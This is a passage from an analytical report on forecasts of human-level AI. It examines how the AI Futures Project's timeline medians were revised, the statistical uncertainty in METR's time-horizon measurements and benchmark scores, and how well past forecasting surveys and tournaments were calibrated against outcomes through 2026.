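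Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They defended the general approach, arguing that when there is little data on an important factor, a forecast has to include it using judgment rather than leave it out. They said the revised models still gave roughly a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Their argument justifies using judgment to choose a curve, but not treating the chosen curve as certain.

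The group's next model shows how much the choice of model can affect a forecast. Using Lifland's estimates, the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, put the median arrival date for a superhuman coder about five years later than the old time-horizon model had. It put the chance of arrival by the old model's median date at 9%. Around two of the five years came from assuming that early AI systems would speed up research less, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computation that experiments need added about another. Revised estimates of other inputs added the rest. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

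The new model still depends heavily on a few guesses. It has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and changing one of them could move its forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. METR's alternative has eight parameters.

### How far the medians moved

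AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland have forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence) over several years. In April 2026, both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
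|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a guess based on his having given a 30% chance by 2040.

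In 2021, Lifland gave a little over a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2036. Three years later his median was 2032. A coherent forecaster would have given such a move at most a little over a 20% chance. From 2021 to April 2025 he revised his median five times (once in mid-2024, to 2035), each time to an earlier date. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen. This suggests that he reacted too slowly to each piece of news. Since then his revisions have gone both ways, as one would expect from a forecaster who uses new information fully.

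Lifland's 2025 range for a superhuman coder has done better so far. By April 2026 his median for a similar but somewhat easier milestone, fully automated coding, was mid-2030, in the middle of the original range. But that range covers more than 24 years, so his median was very unlikely to move outside it within a year.

Cotra's model, Hobbhahn's personal forecast and Lifland's 2021 forecast all gave dates that were too late, or at least their authors and later users came to think so. All three were too late because language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected.

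The revisions of 2025 and 2026 had more specific causes. The AI Futures Project explains that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later 2026 update added two methods of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and the forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

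### The spread in 2026

Other forecasters expect human-level AI much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters when they expected AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

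These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and their median moves to around 2057.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mid-2029 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
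| Lifland, April 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mid-2033 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 |

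Some people in the industry expect it sooner than any of these. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, put AGI one to four years away. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, now weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praised the company for making a prediction that could be proved wrong, but gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

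The panel's forecasts of near-term progress already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. But the experts' date for AGI may depend less on the pace of progress than on doubts about whether such tests measure what professionals do.

Different definitions explain some of the spread, but not the gap between Kokotajlo and the panel. His milestone requires more ability than the panel's, so it should come later unless cost or commercial release delays the panel's version by decades. Yet at the end of 2025 he gave only a 6% chance that AGI would not exist by 2050, while the experts' answers imply a 60% chance. At least one of these probabilities must be badly wrong, and either forecast alone shows little about how much informed people disagree.

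## Measurement error in AI capability, 2021 to 2026

Most forecasts of human-level AI start from an estimate of what AI can do now, so an error in that estimate carries over into the forecast. The estimates come mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### The standard error of a benchmark score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions its makers could have written. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

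√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The same score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021, has a standard error of 3.1 points.

*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) complains that system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model, generally lack uncertainty intervals. It quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who said that the company measures error bars internally but that even the sample size can be ambiguous. His example was a science test in which a model answers each of 150 questions, on three topics, ten times. Suppose 80% of the 1,500 answers are right. If the answers are independent, the standard error is 1.0 percentage points. If the model gets each question either right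 every time or wrong every time, the repeats add no information and the standard error is 3.3 points.

Different questions can also be related, for example because they concern the same passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives standard errors that allow for such clusters of related questions. Suppose the 500 questions cover 100 passages, with five questions on each, and results within a passage have a correlation of 0.5. By the rule of thumb for correlated forecasts, each group of five carries as much information as 1.7 independent questions, so the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 3.1. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. If the clustered standard error is three times the naive one, 500 questions carry as much information as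 about 56 independent ones.

The usual formula also fails on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% interval of 83% to 100%. For a model whose true success rate is 95%, the formula's 95% intervals from 20 questions contain that rate only 64% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find that the formula usually understates uncertainty dramatically on small, specialised benchmarks, and they recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

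A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score, because both answer the same questions. Suppose one model scores 80% on the 500 questions and another scores 83%. If we treat the scores as independent, they differ by only 1.2 standard errors. But if the better model got 25 questions right that the other missed, and missed 10 that the other got right, the gap is 2.5 standard errors, because the questions on which both did equally well don't add to the standard error.

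### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 80% means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the data in more detail.

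The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take people about 30 hours. METR times paid professionals as they attempt the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

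An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is about a tenth of h when β is 0.6.

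To compute the interval, METR draws 79 task families at random from its 79, allowing repeats. It resamples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task the same way, then fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Resampling only the attempts would make the interval much too narrow, because a model's attempts at a given task tend to all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of attempts, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

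### Why the intervals became so wide

In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for the successor model, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test has few very long tasks, and the times humans would need for those tasks are more often guesses.

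Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that it usually fails. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to METR's values for Opus 4.6, the curve still predicts 37% success on a 30-hour task. The test set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

When METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the record. The curve fitted to the original record had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, it could fall more steeply.

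*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows the same weakness with a different set of tasks. It tested how well OpenAI's model does without writing out its reasoning. The set lacked long tasks, so the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail them all. The estimated time horizon fell from 150 minutes to about 19, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

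In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR's intervals have often been a factor of two either way, which for a 40-hour week would mean a range of roughly 20 to 80 hours.

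### Errors outside the intervals

Resampling estimates how much the horizon would change with a different selection of similar tasks. It takes the human times, the shape of the curve and the grading as given, so it can't reveal systematic errors in them. METR tested several alternative assumptions in March 2026, and *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later reanalysed the human times.

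| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting | Recent models down by up to 20% | METR |
| Other reasonable curves | Recent models down by up to 35% | METR |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 down 40%, most others within 5 to 10% | METR |
| Removing random error in human times | Leading models down about 30%, but possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% | METR |
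| Counting people's failed attempts | Up 28 to 47% | ErnestScribbler |
| All human times off by the typical difference between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. These errors probably make models that complete the longest tasks look more capable than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too long by chance. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the public tasks also left out, it was 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the published interval.

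Changing the set of tasks also changes the estimates. For its 2026 version, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its time horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the estimated pace also rose, from a doubling every seven months to one every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Some of that rise is real acceleration, since the old figure averaged over several years.

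Automatic grading can overstate how well AI systems write software, because code may pass every test and still be too messy or incomplete to use. METR has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The available figures are second-hand, from a chatbot's summary posted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. The summary covers METR's work on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in open-source software. According to the summary, the software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to 8 when solutions are judged by the maintainers' standard.

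The same summary reports OpenAI's view that SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen solutions during training. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions and would get 40% of the rest right, it scores 46% instead of 40%. A model that would get 80% of the rest right gains only two points. METR guards against contamination by keeping about 85% of its tasks private. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well were of a type it generally handles well. The 40% drop in its result when public tasks are excluded may therefore reflect the small number of long tasks rather than contamination.

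Wrong reference answers have the opposite effect and matter most for strong models. On a 50-question test, each one lowers the score of a model that answers the question correctly by two percentage points. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that truly errs on 10% of questions will appear to err on 14.5%, and one that truly errs on 1% will appear to err on 6%, so a tenfold reduction in errors will look like a 2.4-fold reduction.

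Results also depend on the budget and tooling that testers give a model, such as how much text it may produce and whether the surrounding software prompts it to check its work. METR chooses the tooling on a small practice set and checks whether the budget was large enough. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes better tooling that let models complete software projects worth months of human work. It estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's set. It attributes most of the gap to the kind of task, but says tooling alone might make a "moderately big difference".

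Horizons seem to be shorter on ordinary work. In early 2026, Redwood Research estimated that they were shorter by a factor of two or three on AI companies' internal tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

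### Comparing old intervals with new values

Henrion and Fischhoff could check old error bars on physical constants against much better later measurements. Only a few such checks are possible for AI.

METR estimated the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 on both its old and new sets of tasks. If the old intervals extended a factor of two either way, one standard error was about 0.35 on a logarithmic scale. The estimate for the March 2023 version fell from 5 minutes to 4, or 0.6 standard errors. The estimate for the November 2023 version fell from 9 minutes to 4, or 2.3 standard errors, which is just outside the old interval. Because METR rounds these horizons to whole minutes, the 2.3 could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.8.

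Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's curve can't flatten over this range. The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better, and for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, its estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For Opus 4.6, by contrast, METR's own alternative estimates all fell inside its interval, which was very wide.

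All of these comparisons reuse many of the same tasks and human times, and some reuse the same attempts. Estimates that share so much data should agree more closely than independent ones, so agreement only weakly supports the intervals and a miss is stronger evidence against them. A replication like NIST's measurement of gravity would need new tasks of the same kind, new human times and the same AI models. Nobody can calculate a surprise index or an inflation factor for time horizons until several such replications exist.

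### Are the intervals honest?

METR defends its intervals by saying that they already include the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks, and that most reasonable changes to the analysis give results within them. When it published the interval for Opus 4.5, it cautioned that it would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour job, because real work is messier and depends on knowledge of the workplace.

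The growth rate is also more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's estimate of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. Even a critical analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's.

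Critics reply that readers treat the chart as a measure of AI's general ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing such conclusions from only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most in 2025. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of one-to-two-hour tasks but received a horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed all the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down.

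There is less agreement about the 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are wrong by a factor of ten because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's own alternative curves made the 80% horizons up to twice as long. In a note, METR (2026) concedes that its curve is too simple to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

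The intervals reflect the uncertainty from selecting tasks, but they are far too narrow as a guide to how long a job AI can do at work. The effect on forecasts depends on whether the error stays constant. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant error of a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about four months, and a factor of 20 shifts it by about 16 months. An error that changes with task length would also distort the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, because METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

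## Forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and milestones, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores avoid some of the trouble with time horizons, because they predict the scores developers will publish rather than what those scores mean for real work. They can also be checked soon. Since 2021 several groups have collected forecasts of AI scores, company revenue and milestones such as a gold medal in mathematics, and enough outcomes are now known to check the forecast ranges.

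### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH contains math contest problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other two benchmarks tested video recognition and resistance to images altered to fool a model. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

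| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four independent outcomes about 5% of the time. The MATH result came out on the deadline day, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecast look much better.

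The forecasters had some excuse, since the average prize was about $20 per question and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded group, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

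A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that the forecasters could have looked at how scores had changed on other new benchmarks. Researchers had tested few models on MATH by 2021, and scores on new benchmarks can jump once people start working on them. On Lambada, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had collected such cases would have given a much wider range.

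Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 and reports the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's range contained the MATH score but missed the MMLU score badly. Its median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimates that combining two existing systems would already have given 74.2%. Over the two years, Hypermind's 90% ranges were too low for three of these six outcomes and contained the other three. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least three of six less than 2% of the time.

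To forecast MATH scores, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and guessed how many points each might add. He assumed that only some of them would happen, and found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points. Most of them happened, and the gain was 18 points. He had also left out the additional training data that usually comes with a larger model.

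In 2021 the forecasters expected a MATH score of 52% by the last deadline, June 2025, with a range of roughly 40 to 60%. By 2025 leading models scored about 97% on a 500-question subset. The range extended 8 points above the median and would have had to extend about 45 to include that score. The software's limit may have kept the range narrow.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI progress that then occurred.

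| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of progress at least as fast as what happened, they should average about 50% for a calibrated group. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would average as low as the experts did about once in 25 tries, and as low as the superforecasters did about once in 1,000.

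These forecasts were too low rather than too narrow. Only the Olympiad result, which the superforecasters had given a probability of under 5%, fell outside their 90% ranges, and no result fell outside the experts'. If we treat the superforecasters' distributions as Normal, the four outcomes were on average 1.4 standard deviations above the centre, and varied by only about 0.5 around that average. If the ranges had only been too narrow, there would have been misses on both sides.

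However, all four outcomes depended on language models improving, so they may amount to little more than one test. If a single cause moved all four by the same amount, they would land at least 1.4 standard deviations above a calibrated group's forecasts about one time in twelve. The experts' forecasts were off by only about half as much, and a miss at least that large would happen nearly one time in four.

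The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000.

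Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute says these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that wasn't enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

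A larger set of questions shows a similar contrast between benchmarks and other measures. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers 69 questions, with forecasts made up to several years ahead. Overall, the outcomes were spread evenly over the percentiles of the crowd's forecasts, as they should be. But this was because opposite errors cancelled, as with the three students in Hamill's example. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. When the outcome fell below the crowd's median, it was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

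### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 for the website AI Digest. Most heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, which made the group far more bullish than most experts. Roughly a third added optional 80% ranges to their forecasts, and Epoch AI reports how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

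| Question | Best value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
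| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% of 111 |

For the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended 80%. For revenue and public opinion, 65% did. These results are much better than psychologists usually find when they ask people for ranges, but seven outcomes are a small test, even with hundreds of ranges. People who chose to give a range may also have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI first scored OSWorld at 66.3% and later raised the score, so coverage on that question may be lower than the table shows.

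The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was accurate, but it lay between an early median that was too low and a later one that was too high. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement. Forecasts made afterwards were about 10 points too high.

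Poor starting information explains some of the other misses. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. Many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might draw scrutiny. On SWE-bench, they expected scores to reach the practical maximum of about 90%, as scores on popular benchmarks often do.

The survey's starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, was months out of date; revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the old figure, but revenue grew 4.8 times from the correct one. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for about half of the error and faster-than-forecast growth for the rest.

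Respondents also gave a median chance of 60% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Epoch AI thinks the weapons forecast was too low because people underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario gave single figures for 2025 instead of ranges, so nobody can calculate its coverage. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that real progress went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would give 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the project averaged by category instead.

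The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as one curve from the project's model and 0.66 times as fast as the curve on its published chart, which contained an error.

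*AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, so it was not very surprising that actual progress fell behind the scenario. But their model's curve for progress at the scenario's pace also implies that by the end of 2026, AI will complete tasks of about three work weeks with 80% reliability. The longest horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is about one work week, at 50% reliability. Its 80% horizon must be shorter, so progress has fallen short of that curve by at least a factor of three.

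The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review, has also made predictions that came true late. It has graded its own one-year predictions since 2018, and according to its *Predictions*, the misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra placed third in the AI Digest survey, although she overestimated almost every benchmark and expected revenue of only $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March the forecast already looked too low to her. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a 40-hour work week, is at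 the upper edge of her 60% range, and it is too uncertain to show whether the true value is inside or outside that range.

Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. When she scored them in August on Planned Obsolescence, AI had clearly achieved two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably achieved a third, writing a simple visual novel, but it hadn't clearly organised a child's birthday party or made a coherent four-minute film. It had arguably achieved one of the harder tasks, research fit for a top mathematics journal, though some readers doubted that AI could write the paper well enough.

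Cotra's 20% forecasts implied one success in five, and the easier tasks still had more than four months to go. She nevertheless judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts underestimated progress more clearly. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

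According to a reader's comment, however, that score meant five problems out of 15. The Clopper-Pearson method gives this a 95% interval of 12% to 62%, so the model's true ability could have been close to the forecast. The forecast still missed, because the question concerned the highest score anyone would report. When many models take a short test, the highest score is partly luck, and forecasters need to raise their estimates to allow for that.

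The panel's time horizon forecasts showed the same pattern. When its spring 2026 survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and within 18 days it had nearly reached the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from the 3.1 hours METR measured in May, it would reach eight hours around October 2026.

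Medians don't show how unsure the panel was. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 49% of the total variation comes from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, a range for the whole panel should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's.

### The Millennium Prize problems

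In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less.

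Two of the problems were solved in autumn 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

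The 10% forecast for 2027 can't be compared directly with these dates, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. The panel's question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027, even though the proofs came before that year began. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the recognition rule. He gave 40% for 2030.

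The 20% forecast for 2030 is a better test, because a proof published by the end of 2028 could count. The forecast will probably turn out to have been too low, though recognition isn't automatic, and the institute took about seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. Even a calibrated forecaster's 20% events happen one time in five, so a single such event wouldn't show that the panel's median was badly calibrated.

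The reasoning behind the lowest forecasts proved less accurate than the median forecast. Many sceptical panellists argued that current AI methods could not produce the new concepts such problems require, and a tenth of the experts put the chance at 10% or less even by 2040. More confident panellists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. His timing was only a few months too early, although a different company solved one first.

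Forecasters on Metaculus were also cautious. isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), with 230 forecasters, stood at 38% in November 2025. In mid-2026 the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. That question requires the AI to work independently and a paper to appear in a journal, so the proof by Alpöge and Claude may not count.

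### A faster trend in 2026

If OpenAI's data are a good guide, forecasters who extrapolated from earlier years had little chance of predicting the pace of AI progress in 2026. In November the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

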